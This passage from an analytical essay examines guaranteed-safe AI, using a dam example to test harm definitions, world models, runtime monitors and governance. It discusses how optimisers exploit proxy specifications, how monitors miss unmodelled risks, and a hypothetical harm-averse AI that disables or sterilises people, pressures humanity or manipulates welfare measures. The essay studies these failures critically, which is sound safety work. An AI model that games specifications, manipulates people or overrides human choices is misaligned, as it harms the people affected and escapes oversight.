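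For the new applications, ARIA asks teams to build security-critical software and prove its key properties under a stated threat model. They work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team then tries to break what they have built. This is a sensible way to find errors in a specification, since the attackers are free to ignore it. But the predicates cover only the software's behavior, such as which messages a firewall may pass, so a firewall can satisfy them whether it protects a waterworks or a criminal's server.

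The stated reasons for the change concern the speed of AI progress, the open availability of dangerous models and the prospects for international agreement. None of them is that anyone tried to define harm and failed, so the change is not evidence that harm predicates are unworkable. It does mean there will be less evidence about whether they work, because a certified controller for a power grid or a supply chain would have needed a written account of which outcomes are unacceptable for the people who depend on that system, while a firewall mostly doesn't need one.

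Harm remains part of the theoretical work. ARIA lists 22 theory teams in the programme, and their task is to design languages in which a certificate can show that a controller, combined with a world model, meets its specification. Ammann's thesis still gives one example of such a specification as a limit on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". This is looser than Dalrymple's 2024 formula, which counts the cases where someone is harmed who would not have been if the AI had done nothing. Ammann's wording could also mean a limit on how much the AI raises the overall rate of harm.

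The two readings give different results for the drug trial in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survive. The treatment passes any limit on the increase in deaths, but a verifier with only the trial data could not certify it under the 2024 formula, because the data don't show how many patients it kills. Both readings also need a definition of doing nothing. This is no easier to define for a firewall than for a dam, since a firewall that does nothing might let every message through or block them all.

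## Whether the predicates track what people care about

The table below applies five of the predicates to the dam, with closed gates as the default wherever a predicate needs one.

| Condition | Hold | Slow release | Fast release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a village flood at most 0.01 | fails (0.1) | passes (0) | passes (0) |
| Expected counterfactual harm at most 0.05 | passes (0) | fails (0.18) | fails (0.18) |
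| Probability of causing harm at most 0.01, default utility 0.75 | fails (0.1) | passes (0) | passes (0) |
| Expected side effects (lost reservoir levels) at most 0.4 | passes (0) | passes (0.30) | fails (0.60) |
| Strict non-interference with the villagers' welfare | passes | fails | fails |

No action passes all five conditions. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the flood limit requires the controller to release water at least 90% of the time, and the limit on counterfactual harm allows a release at most 28% of the time.

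Most of the conflict comes from the choice of default. If slow release is the default, both releases pass all five conditions, and holding passes only the limit on side effects. The arithmetic is correct with either default, so people have to choose between them on other grounds.

### Two aims for a predicate

A designer could try to match the ordinary concept of harm, with a predicate that classifies an action as harmful exactly when people would. Or the designer could aim only for a sufficient condition for safety, so that every action that passes is acceptable, even if the predicate also rejects some actions that people would consider harmless.

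A predicate meant to match the ordinary concept of harm is wrong whenever its results differ from people's judgments, in either direction. If it is meant for safety, it can reject some harmless actions but must not accept dangerous ones. It can also miss small harms, such as the theft of golf clubs, because a certificate against catastrophe would still be useful. Much of the philosophical literature tests definitions against the ordinary concept, so a counterexample from it may matter little for safety. For example, if a definition wrongly implies that the officer harmed the drowning soldier, a verifier that uses it will be slightly too strict.

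An overly strict predicate is safe only if the fallback is safe. When the predicate wrongly rejects an action, a controller that always has to do something can be forced into a worse one. For example, strict non-interference rejects the water release that would save the village, so the gates stay shut and the dam breaks.

### How people judge harm and causation

Knobe and Fraser (2008) told participants about a receptionist who keeps a supply of pens. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't.

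The but-for test gives the same result for the professor and the other person who took a pen, because a pen would have been left if either had refrained. The default utility of Beckers and colleagues doesn't separate them either, since it describes how well off the receptionist should be, regardless of who took the pens. The default action of Richens and colleagues can separate them, because the professor's default is to leave the pens alone, but the modeller then has to know the department's rules about pens.

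Omissions show a similar pattern. In a story that Spranca, Minsk and Baron used in 1991, a tennis player takes his opponent to dinner, knowing that the salad dressing contains something the opponent is allergic to. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in the other the opponent orders it first and he says nothing. Many participants judged him worse for recommending it, although his intention and the result were the same in both endings. Counterfactual harm also separates the two endings if silence is the default action, counting only the recommendation as harm. The causal definition counts both as harm if good health is the default utility, because he could have given a warning. In other experiments, participants classed several well-known philosophical cases as *enabling* harm, which they distinguished from both doing and allowing it. None of the formal definitions has a separate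 category for enabling.

People care about the comparison at the centre of the counterfactual account. *How the Source, Inevitability and Means of Bringing About Harm Interact* reports five experiments on harming someone as a means to a greater good. Participants found this more permissible when it left the victim no worse off than they would otherwise have been, and less permissible when it required direct physical contact. Their judgments also depended on whether the threat came from a machine, a person or nature. None of the formulas includes contact or the source of the threat, so a harm score alone won't reproduce people's judgments. This doesn't refute the formulas, because participants were judging permissibility, which a definition of harm can leave to a separate rule.

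The word "harm" is also ambiguous. Schein and Gray's 2015 studies of moral judgment counted murder, stealing and adultery as forms of harm, and critics objected that people often use "harmful" to mean wrong or unjust. In the approach where a system learns the event H from human labels, labellers may call an action harmful because they disapprove of it. The system would then learn to predict disapproval, and could miss injuries that nobody thinks are anyone's fault.

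### Doubts that harm is one concept

Ben Bradley argued in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) that no existing account of harm meets all the reasonable requirements for one, and that moral theorists should stop relying on the notion. Alastair Norcross takes the less drastic view that whether an act harmed someone depends on which alternative the context of the conversation picks out to compare it with, so there is no further fact about whether it "really" did.

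*Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against Norcross and points out that people of almost any moral outlook will want to be able to say that an act harmed a particular person. That shows a need for such judgments, but several different concepts might be meeting it. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg offer a single analysis of harm as a negative influence on someone's well-being, and argue that it does better than both the counterfactual and the causal accounts. Those two accounts already have formulas, but putting the new one into a specification would first require a way to calculate negative influence.

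Other philosophers still define harm by comparison but use a different baseline. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a causal account with a *historical* baseline, where the test is whether an event made a person worse off than she was before it. Suppose the villagers' welfare is 1 before the season starts. In heavy rain, slow release leaves them at 0.8, so on this baseline it seems to harm them, even though the alternative was a flooded village.

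The counterfactual account also has trouble with people who would never have existed without the action being judged. This is Derek Parfit's *non-identity problem*, which *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) lists among five serious objections to the account. A policy that changes when people meet and have children changes who is born, so the people born later can't say they would have been better off without it. If someone who comes to harm exists only because the AI acted, the result of Dalrymple's sample formula depends on whether a person who doesn't exist counts as unharmed.

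Bradley's advice may be good engineering for a safety specification. A developer can drop the word "harm" and write separate conditions, such as "no one ends up worse off than under slow release" and "no one's welfare falls below 0.75". Someone then has to choose the conditions openly and check that at least one action meets them all.

### A claimed proof of impossibility

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims that no formal specification can capture harm completely. Let O be the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless, and let I stand for the information in the specification. The *entropy* H(O) is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the verdict on a randomly chosen case. The mutual information I(O; I) is the part of this uncertainty that the specification removes. The theorem states that if O is external to the specification, then

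I(O; I) < H(O)

In the proof sketch, Young argues that O contains information the specification lacks, because O is external. A perfect specification would make the two sides of the inequality equal, which would mean that it fully determines O. Young takes this to contradict the first claim and concludes that the inequality is strict.

The argument depends on the meaning of "external". If it means only that the standard comes from outside the specification, the first step doesn't follow. Suppose a court marks each of 1,000 cases as harmful or harmless, everyone accepts its list, and a developer copies the list into a specification. The standard comes from outside, but the copy determines every verdict in the list, so the two sides are equal. If "external" means that the specification cannot fully determine the standard, the theorem is true but assumes its conclusion.

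Young also proposes a test that measures H(O) by how much people disagree and compares it with what a system's predictions capture. But the test uses the weaker inequality I(O; I) ≤ H(O), which holds for any two variables, so no measurement could refute it. Disagreement also doesn't measure H(O). If everyone agrees that the same half of the cases are harmful, H(O) is 1 bit even though nobody disagrees.

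The ratio I(O; I)/H(O) is meant to measure how well aligned a system is, with higher values being better. However, a specification that swapped the labels "safe" and "harmful" in every case would still get a perfect score of 1, because reversing its labels recovers the right answers.

Another argument uses *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely people's interpretations of a word vary. Young presents the results as conjectures and accepts that others could challenge the main proof's assumptions. The first conjecture is that a specification can't be guaranteed to match the standard if its terms are ambiguous. To support this, Young infers from H(O) being above zero that the specification must miss some of it. A fair coin toss and an exact record of it are a counterexample to this inference, since each has 1 bit of entropy and they share the whole bit.

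Disagreement still limits specifications, even without the theorem. If 60% of people call a case harmful and 40% don't, a specification can record both percentages exactly. But the dam controller has to open the gates or leave them shut, and at least 40% of people will disagree with whichever verdict it acts on.

A list also doesn't settle cases that aren't on it. Ten unlisted yes-or-no cases could be decided in 1,024 ways, all consistent with what the court wrote. A general rule covers new cases, but people may reject its results when they see them.

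Neither limit rules out a predicate that is merely sufficient for safety. A rule that lets a machine do only one well-understood thing could still be safe, even though it would score badly on Young's ratio because it gives very little information about which other actions are harmful. Young's practical advice, which is sensible even without the proof, is that systems should recognise disputed or unfamiliar cases and be cautious in them.

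### Goodhart's law and limits that a system can satisfy

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse and colleagues proved a formal version of Goodhart's law, the tendency of proxies to fail under optimisation. They call a proxy *hackable* if changing the policy can raise the proxy score while lowering the true score. When the system may choose any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is not hackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true score, or if one of the two scores is the same for every policy.

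The dam example shows why random policies matter. Suppose the true score is average welfare, which is 0.9 for holding and 0.8 for either release, and the proxy is the average final water level, which is 1.8 for holding, 1 for slow release and 0 for fast release. Among these three actions, a higher proxy score never comes with lower welfare. But a controller that holds with probability 0.1 and otherwise releases fast has an average welfare of 0.81 and an average level of 0.18. Always releasing slowly instead raises the average level to 1 but lowers average welfare to 0.80.

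The theorem shows that a bad trade exists, but an optimiser may never make it. Here, always holding gives both the highest water level and the highest average welfare.

Whatever else a system is maximising can still give it a reason to exploit a specification it has already satisfied. Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI overlook this if they reply that such a system has no reason to do so.

Suppose one in every thousand plans that the predicate permits is harmful, and the harmful plans are the most profitable. A system that picks a permitted plan at random does harm with probability 0.001. A system that compares 10,000 random permitted plans and takes the most profitable does harm with probability above 0.9999. To get the full benefit of the reply, the developer also has to cap the task, so that the system stops at the first permitted plan that is good enough. The risk then returns to about 0.001,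 provided that harmful plans are no more common among the good-enough plans than among the rest.

### Harm-avoiding rules that aren't safe

D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that even a system that perfectly followed the right harm-avoiding principles might be dangerous. Deontology is the family of moral theories based on duties and prohibitions. Moderate versions hold that the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting to the same degree. Richens and colleagues' harm aversion formalizes a similar idea.

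His main example concerns having children. A new person will experience both pains and pleasures. If causing her pains counts as harming her, causing her pleasures counts as benefiting her, and benefits must far outweigh harms to justify them, then creating an ordinary life is wrong. An AI system that accepted this would not necessarily attack anyone, because most deontologists think each agent should watch over its own conduct. But it might expect people to use it to create vast numbers of new beings, for instance by having it help them settle other galaxies. On some versions of deontology, it should then prevent its own future wrongdoing, perhaps by disabling or sterilising people now. It could also try to persuade humanity to stop having children, which its rules might not forbid.

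The formula for counterfactual harm partly avoids this argument because it compares a person's total utility in the two cases instead of adding up her pains separately, so a life that is good overall counts as no harm. The problem returns when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose that not existing has utility 0, and a new person has a 90% chance of a life worth 0.5 and a 10% chance of a life worth −1. Creating her has an expected benefit of 0.45 and an expected harm of 0.1, so an agent with a harm aversion above 3.5 would oppose it. Richens and colleagues used harm aversions of up to 100 for the drug doses.

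A person who reached such a conclusion would probably take it as evidence against the theory. D'Alessandro thinks we can't count on an AI system to do the same. He claims that many attractive moral rules carry this kind of risk, not that moral rules could never produce safe behaviour.

The obvious remedy is to add absolute safety constraints, roughly as guaranteed-safe AI proposes. D'Alessandro objects that nearly every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on all such risk would stop the system from acting. A probability threshold avoids this but is arbitrary, and it gives the system no reason to prefer the less harmful of two forbidden actions, even when the choice is between a thousand deaths and human extinction. Rulebooks can supply this preference by scoring and ranking violations, and a developer can accept an arbitrary threshold if the right people chose it.

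So his argument applies most strongly to systems that have harm avoidance as a goal. A constraint forbids certain plans without giving the system a goal of preventing harm. But a limit on the total harm a system causes over many years could have a similar effect to such a goal, because the system might stay within the limit by controlling how people use it, unless the specification also forbids that.

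### Manipulation and gradual loss of control

D'Alessandro also doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between manipulation and rational persuasion by a very skilled speaker. A sufficiently persuasive AI system wouldn't need to deceive anyone, and pressure comes in many degrees. Welfare-based predicates can even reward manipulation. Suppose the world model measures the villagers' welfare by how satisfied they say they are. A controller that talked them into liking flooded fields could raise their welfare under slow release from 0.8 to 1, which would reduce the expected counterfactual harm from 0.18 to 0.

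Gradual loss of control is hard to detect for a different reason. Suppose the engineers who used to run the dam get out of practice, and each season their chance of being able to take over in an emergency falls by 5% of its current value. If it starts at 1, it is about 0.21 after thirty seasons. A rule that allowed a loss of at most 0.05 per season, measured from the previous season, would permit every step of this decline.

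Relative reachability and attainable utility measure side effects by what the *agent* can still reach or achieve, so they can miss options that people have lost. If the controller can still set the reservoir to any level, these measures record no loss, even if nobody else can. Non-interference is also little help if the engineers stopped practising by their own choice.

The same thing could happen to whole institutions. Ammann's thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme lists as an open problem whether institutions can absorb the new technology without people losing their current means of holding those institutions to their interests. For a dam, a developer could directly write a narrower condition, such as requiring that the engineers be able to run the gates by hand within an hour, and test it with regular drills.

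### Who chooses the defaults and thresholds

ARIA put £3.4 million into a call for research on how the programme's technology could be governed, including how representative groups could deliberate about safety specifications. It funded six teams, among them Aviv Ovadya's on deliberative specifications and Markus Brill's on aggregating safety preferences. The goal in Ammann's thesis is for specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

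Developers already combine people's judgments when they train language models on choices between pairs of answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that this implicitly assumes a single human intuition behind all the choices. Social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, makes no such assumption and studies how to combine judgments fairly when people really disagree. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls disagreement over how AI should behave fundamentally unsolvable, but notes that people widely accept voting as a way to manage it.

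A single limit is easy to set by vote. Suppose five villagers propose flood limits of 0.001, 0.01, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the village adopts the median, 0.01. If each villager prefers limits closer to her own proposal, nobody can gain by exaggerating, whereas anyone could shift the average by naming an extreme figure. Several limits are harder to set, because separate votes can produce a combination that no action satisfies. For example, clear majorities could approve both the flood limit and the limit on counterfactual harm in the opening table, leaving the controller no permitted action.

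People could vote on the actions instead. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society consents to when each voter ranks the options and says which ones she accepts. Their paper from Brill's ARIA project, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, gives three reasons to withhold consent: too few voters accept the option, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

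Suppose seven householders and three farmers vote on the dam. The householders accept both releases but not holding. The farmers accept only holding, and they like fast release least because it empties the reservoir. Under simple majority approval, both releases pass.

To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. In their *disapproval veto core*, a group can block an option if all its members reject it and all of them prefer more than a certain fraction of the options to it. That fraction is 1 minus the group's share of the voters. The farmers are 30% of the voters, so they can block fast release only if they prefer more than 70% of the options to it. They prefer two out of three, or 67%, so they can't block it.

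The *approval-weighted* version compares the size of the group with the number of voters who accept the option. For fast release the ratio is 3/7, or 0.43, so the farmers can now block it if they prefer more than 57% of the options to it, which they do. They can't block slow release, because they prefer only one option in three to it. The householders block holding, so slow release is the only option left.

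Dong and colleagues tested these rules on five datasets. In 50 of 319 votes on AI answers to ethical questions, and in 37 of 60 votes on who should receive a kidney, majority approval accepted options that a minority could have blocked under the first veto rule. In all 60 kidney votes, that veto rule accepted at least one option that fewer than half of the voters approved. The approval-weighted rule did neither, as its definition guarantees.

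These rules assume that voters are honest, and their results depend on how someone lists the options. If the engineers split slow release into a daytime and a night-time version, the farmers prefer three of the four options to fast release, and they can block it even under the first veto rule. The dam itself has not changed, just as it had not when a finer gauge altered the side-effect scores. Somebody also has to decide who votes, including whether people downstream do. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report who defines a safety constraint and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. A certificate could include that information with little extra work.

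### Testing a specification against intent

Even if a community chooses a condition fairly, an engineer can write it down wrongly. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses this problem for software. If a user asks a program to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, she may want 1, 2, 3, 4, or she may want every repeated number gone, which leaves 1, 3, 4. A verifier can prove that a program does what either reading requires, but only the user knows which she meant.

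Lahiri proposes two tests for a specification, both using examples of correct behaviour. A specification is *sound* if it accepts all the examples. It is *complete* to the extent that it rejects versions of them whose outputs have been altered to be wrong. For a safety predicate, poor soundness makes the system less useful, and poor completeness allows dangerous behaviour.

The completeness test can find errors that experts miss. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. The corrected version also required the result to include every shared element. Harm predicates have the same weakness if a system can always satisfy them by doing nothing.

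To apply the test to the dam, suppose the villagers accept an outcome in which their houses are dry, the reservoir is at level 1, the fields have been under clean water and the engineers can still run the gates. They would object to any one of four changes: the houses are flooded, the reservoir is empty, the water is poisoned or the engineers are locked out. The flood predicate rejects only the first, so its completeness is 25%. Adding a limit on how far the water may fall would raise it to 50%. Both scores cover only the changes someone thought to try.

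People's time is limited, so it makes sense to ask them about cases where the candidate specifications disagree. The tool TiCoder does this for programs by showing the user examples on which different versions of the code give different results. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on short benchmark problems, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

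The opening table can serve as such a questionnaire. Suppose the villagers accept always releasing slowly but reject always holding and always releasing fast. None of the five conditions matches all three answers on its own, but the flood limit and the side-effect limit together do. Many other specifications would also match them, so the developer would need to ask about more cases. For this purpose, Ammann's programme is looking for tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

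The method also relies on people being able to judge the cases they see. Villagers can easily judge a flooded street, but if they see only one season at a time, they are unlikely to notice that the engineers are losing their skills. The developer would have to show them the thirtieth season as well.

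## Who audits the world model

On warm weekends, people camp on the dry riverbed below the dam. The world model has variables for the rain, the gates, the reservoir, the village and the villagers' welfare, but none for campers. A verifier therefore certifies slow release, with a flood probability of 0. The proof is correct and the village stays dry, but the first release of the summer sweeps the campers away.

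A broader definition of harm would not have protected the people left out of the model. Dalrymple's sample specification limits the chance that the controller harms any person v in a set V, but V contains only the people in the model. "Harm to anyone in the valley" therefore covers only the people the modeller thought to include.

### Four kinds of error

The campers are a variable missing from the model. A model can also have the wrong probabilities, the wrong causal structure or too coarse a description, and each kind of error needs its own test.

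| Error | At the dam | A test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong probabilities | Heavy rain comes in three seasons out of ten, not one | Compare the forecasts with weather records |
| Wrong causal structure | The modeller thinks that rain floods the low fields and released water does not | Open the gates on dry days |
| Missing variable | People camp on the riverbed | Inspect the valley, and investigate injuries that the model cannot explain |
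| Too coarse a description | The model has one water level per season, but a release begins with a sudden surge | Measure every hour, or compare with a finer model |

An auditor needs many years of weather records to check a probability. Suppose she rejects the model if at least five of twenty seasons have heavy rain. She will wrongly reject it about 4% of the time if the true chance of heavy rain is 0.1, as in the model, and wrongly accept it about 24% of the time if the true chance is 0.3. The probabilities of rare events are much harder to check. A century of records will most likely contain no dam failures, whether the chance of failure each season is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

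More records don't help if the model's causal structure is wrong. Suppose past operators released water only in heavy rain. The fields were wet whenever they released, so a model in which only rain wets the fields fits the records perfectly. That model fails when a controller releases water in light rain. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives a similar example for driverless cars. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know what happens to a particular car when visibility gets worse. Trial releases would expose the error at the dam, but even a perfect experiment leaves some causal questions open, such as how many patients a drug kills.

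Missing variables are the hardest errors to find. The campers have no effect on the rain, the reservoir or the village, so a model that omits them still predicts all three correctly. Checking predictions reveals a missing variable only if that variable affects something the model predicts. Otherwise, someone has to walk along the river or ask the people who fish there. Ordinary testing has an advantage over proof here, because a small trial release takes place in the real valley, with whoever is there. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to keep testing as part of a portfolio of methods, and missing variables seem to me the best reason to do so.

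### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5, by how much safety each kind would bring if developers managed to build it.

| Level | Kind of world model | For the dam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so that assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code | A controller trained on past seasons |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts gauge readings from gate positions |
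| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to particular human-made models | A program that proposes many models of the valley, including the one hydrologists already use |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hydrologists and engineers read every variable and equation |
| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics | A proof that connects the valley model to the physics of water and concrete |
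| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | "The controller never commands a fast release" |

Level 5, the top level, is less useful than its rank suggests. No flood condition can hold there, because in some possible world the village floods whatever the controller does. The conditions that can hold are mostly about the AI system itself. The paper also puts hand-written models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. By its own definitions, Level 3 seems a better fit, since engineers rarely prove that their equations follow from fundamental physics.

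One system can mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating sensors very rigorously while using weaker models of social life. But none of the levels ensures that anyone notices the campers. At Level 3, noticing them depends on whether an expert happens to know about them. At Level 4, physics determines what the water does to a person on the riverbed, but not whether a person is there.

### Sound abstraction

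A coarse model can still support a valid guarantee if it errs in the right direction. Let f describe how a detailed model with states X changes in one step, and let g do the same for a simpler model with states A. A relation a links each detailed state to the simple states that describe it. The simpler model is a *sound abstraction* if

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

Read from left to right, one side describes taking a step in the detailed model and then simplifying the result, and the other describes simplifying first and then taking a step in the simple model. Whatever can happen in the detailed model must also be possible in the simple one.

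Suppose the reservoir is 30 metres deep. An engineer calls it "full" from 20 metres up, "half full" from 10 to 20, and "nearly empty" below 10. A slow release lowers the water by 8 to 12 metres. If the water starts at 25 metres, a release takes the reservoir from full to half full. But from 30 metres the water may end at 22, which is still full, and from 20 metres it may end at 8, which is nearly empty. A sound rule for releases from "full" has to allow all three results, so she can't use it to prove that a release from 25 metres leaves the reservoir at least half full, although it does. Narrower bands would let her prove more, but they make the model larger and harder to check.

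*In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, relies on the idea that a model can be accurate without being exact. For instance, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees is enough if the danger starts at 60. Ammann also mentions a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned in simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was hard to model, but three extra springs in the simulator approximated it well enough for the robot to beat most people. She acknowledges that this abstraction has no certified error bound. The robot is good evidence that simple models can be useful, but it doesn't support the claim that anyone can prove them sound.

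Level 4 would need such a proof at every step from particles to valleys. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson, Omohundro argues that known physics completely describes everything in ordinary human experience and that engineers' models already rest on it. Another participant replies that the approximations between levels differ from one application to the next, and that engineers usually fill the gaps with measurements. On this view, someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not work out how it freezes under pressure. A third participant defends the physics and expects that a computer with unlimited power would get the freezing point right, but probably agrees with the objection as it applies to formal verification. The objection matters for Level 4 because a proof needs the intermediate steps,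 even if nobody doubts the underlying physics.

### People as sets of behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same caution to people. They list what a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and require the policy to be safe in every case. They call this *nondeterminism*. They think a readable model that predicted people accurately would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

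Suppose the engineers learn about the campers and add them to the model as people who may be on the riverbed. If they are there, either release sweeps them away, and holding the water does the same with probability 0.1, when there is heavy rain. None of these actions now keeps the probability of harm below 0.01.

The engineers could install a siren, but they would then need to list the possible responses to it. Campers might leave within ten minutes, leave within an hour, or sleep through it. A release still fails if the list includes sleeping through it. Without that response, a release after an hour's warning passes, but the certificate depends on nobody sleeping through the siren. The modelling method can't decide which responses belong on the list, so an auditor would need to examine that choice.

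The problem is worse for an AI system that talks to people. A commenter on Ammann's essay asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A list of possible reactions wide enough to be safe might include almost any reaction to any message, and the verifier would then have to forbid conversation.

### How a guarantee decays

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple formula for the effect of model error. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each one. Then the system meets its specification in the real world with probability at least

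(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, the guarantee falls quickly:

| Steps | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 8,760 (one per hour for a year) | 0.0002 |

To keep the guarantee at 0.99 over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.00001. The guarantee is only a lower limit, and the system may be much safer because many errors in a model do no damage.

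The formula assumes that the chance of error at each step is at most ε, *given that the model has been right so far*. If the model is instead certain to fail exactly once, at a random point in the 1,000 steps, each step considered alone has a 0.001 chance of error. But the chance of finishing without an error is 0, not the 0.37 that the formula gives.

Somebody also has to estimate ε. For random faults, such as a gauge that sometimes sticks, past records give a reasonable figure. But omitting the campers makes the model wrong in the same way every warm weekend, and an estimate based on how well it has predicted water levels would miss this error.

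### Monitors and backup controllers

One way to limit the decay is to certify shorter periods. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a certificate could expire after a fixed time, after which the system would shut down or move to a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again.

They also recommend that AI systems in general have a *runtime monitor* like the one in their sketch of a driverless car, which hands control to a backup when the sensors contradict the world model. Switching the AI off instead may not be safe, for example if it is driving. Dalrymple's check that a backup could still rescue the system only has to cover a short period ahead, about two steps in the version Ammann describes, called *black-box simplex*.

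Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, likes monitoring but says it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This seems unfair to the proposal, because it guarantees safety only if the world model is right, and monitoring checks that condition.

The monitor can check only part of the world model, though. At the dam, it would detect three heavy seasons in a row, which have a probability of only 0.001 under the model, and it would detect a leak. But it has no sensor on the riverbed, so it would report that everything was normal while the campers drowned. If the controller is holding the water and the first sign of trouble is the dam breaking, no backup can help. A backup that opens the gates slowly is also dangerous to the campers, so it needs a model with weaker assumptions than the main controller's, as Dalrymple and colleagues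 propose for driverless cars.

Zou also points out that the perception software, planner, simulator, monitor and safety case may each come with their own assumptions about uncertainty and acceptable risk. A monitor can then confirm one set of assumptions while the certificate depends on another.

### Can anyone model an open-ended setting?

Dickson argues that developers will not get strong guarantees about the physical world any time soon. His best example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. He says engineers used a formal verification tool to show that the code would not fail because of its own bugs. The tool did not guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that every transistor in the computer would work. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software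 would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

He then turns to biology. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell with two billion atoms. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to cause harm. A model would also need data on the starting state, and mapping a millionth of one human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, it isn't clear whose minds the developer would have to model.

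Some of this criticism applies only to a stronger claim than anyone needs to make. A model that uses sets and bounds doesn't require the exact state of every cell, and a machine that refuses a fixed list of pathogens doesn't require a simulated body. A commenter on Dickson's essay makes a sharper objection with an example from computing, where every bit can in principle be known. Suppose a program sends innocent requests that happen to trigger an undiscovered bug in someone else's database server. A developer can prove that her own program resists attack, but to prove that it threatens nothing else, she would need a model of every system it might contact, including bugs nobody has found. This is the same problem as in the campers example, without the complications of biology.

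In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds complains that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong. He has also accused advocates, as a group, of making incompatible arguments, because they cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to show that it is needed.

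Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers. The first is that the world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee rather than a false one. This works for errors the modeller can anticipate, but she can't assign uncertainty to a variable she hasn't thought of.

They also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if a system can do this, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. I don't find this convincing. A dangerous system needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the system might choose. The system's knowledge could also be stored in a neural network that no auditor can read.

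The third answer is the strongest. Every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A developer who relies on testing assumes that the future will resemble the tests, often without saying so. An auditor can go through a world model's equations one by one and object to them, but only the assumptions the modeller wrote down can be checked this way. The assumption that there are no campers on the riverbed is implicit in the lack of a variable for them, and an auditor who reads only what is written may never think of it.

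Omohundro suggests instead changing the system until someone can verify it. For example, engineers can design software for verification, so that nobody has to verify arbitrary software. At the dam, this would mean fencing off the riverbed so that a model that leaves out campers becomes accurate. This is a good plan for infrastructure, and it explains why the most credible applications are firewalls and aircraft. It is much less appealing for systems that deal with the public, because it would mean simplifying people's lives to fit the model.

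### Developers and regulators

The developer knows the system best but also has the most to gain from a favourable model. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on a developer's own assessment. The regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees. The plane had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb, and Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if this happened by mistake, the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it in time. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator, but after two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people, the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

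Such an assessment can be worthless despite sound reasoning if its list of things a pilot might do is too short. Regulators are supposed to catch this. Dalrymple and colleagues write that in other safety-critical industries, a developer must state all the assumptions behind its risk figures so that the regulator and the public can challenge them. They hope world models will allow the same for AI. The 737 MAX case suggests that stating an assumption isn't enough unless someone outside the company has the time, expertise and authority to test it.

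AI laws so far do little to require outside audits of world models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an outside audit. The European Union's AI Act comes closer. Providers of systems it classes as high-risk will have to document their main design choices and the assumptions behind them, which could cover a world model if the system had one, but the Act doesn't specifically require an outsider to check that the model is true.

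### How well people review formal models

Level 3 depends on experts, whose knowledge is narrow. A hydrologist will find a wrong flow rate but may know nothing about weekend visitors. Model builders therefore need to consult widely, as ARIA's supply-chain team did in more than 80 interviews.

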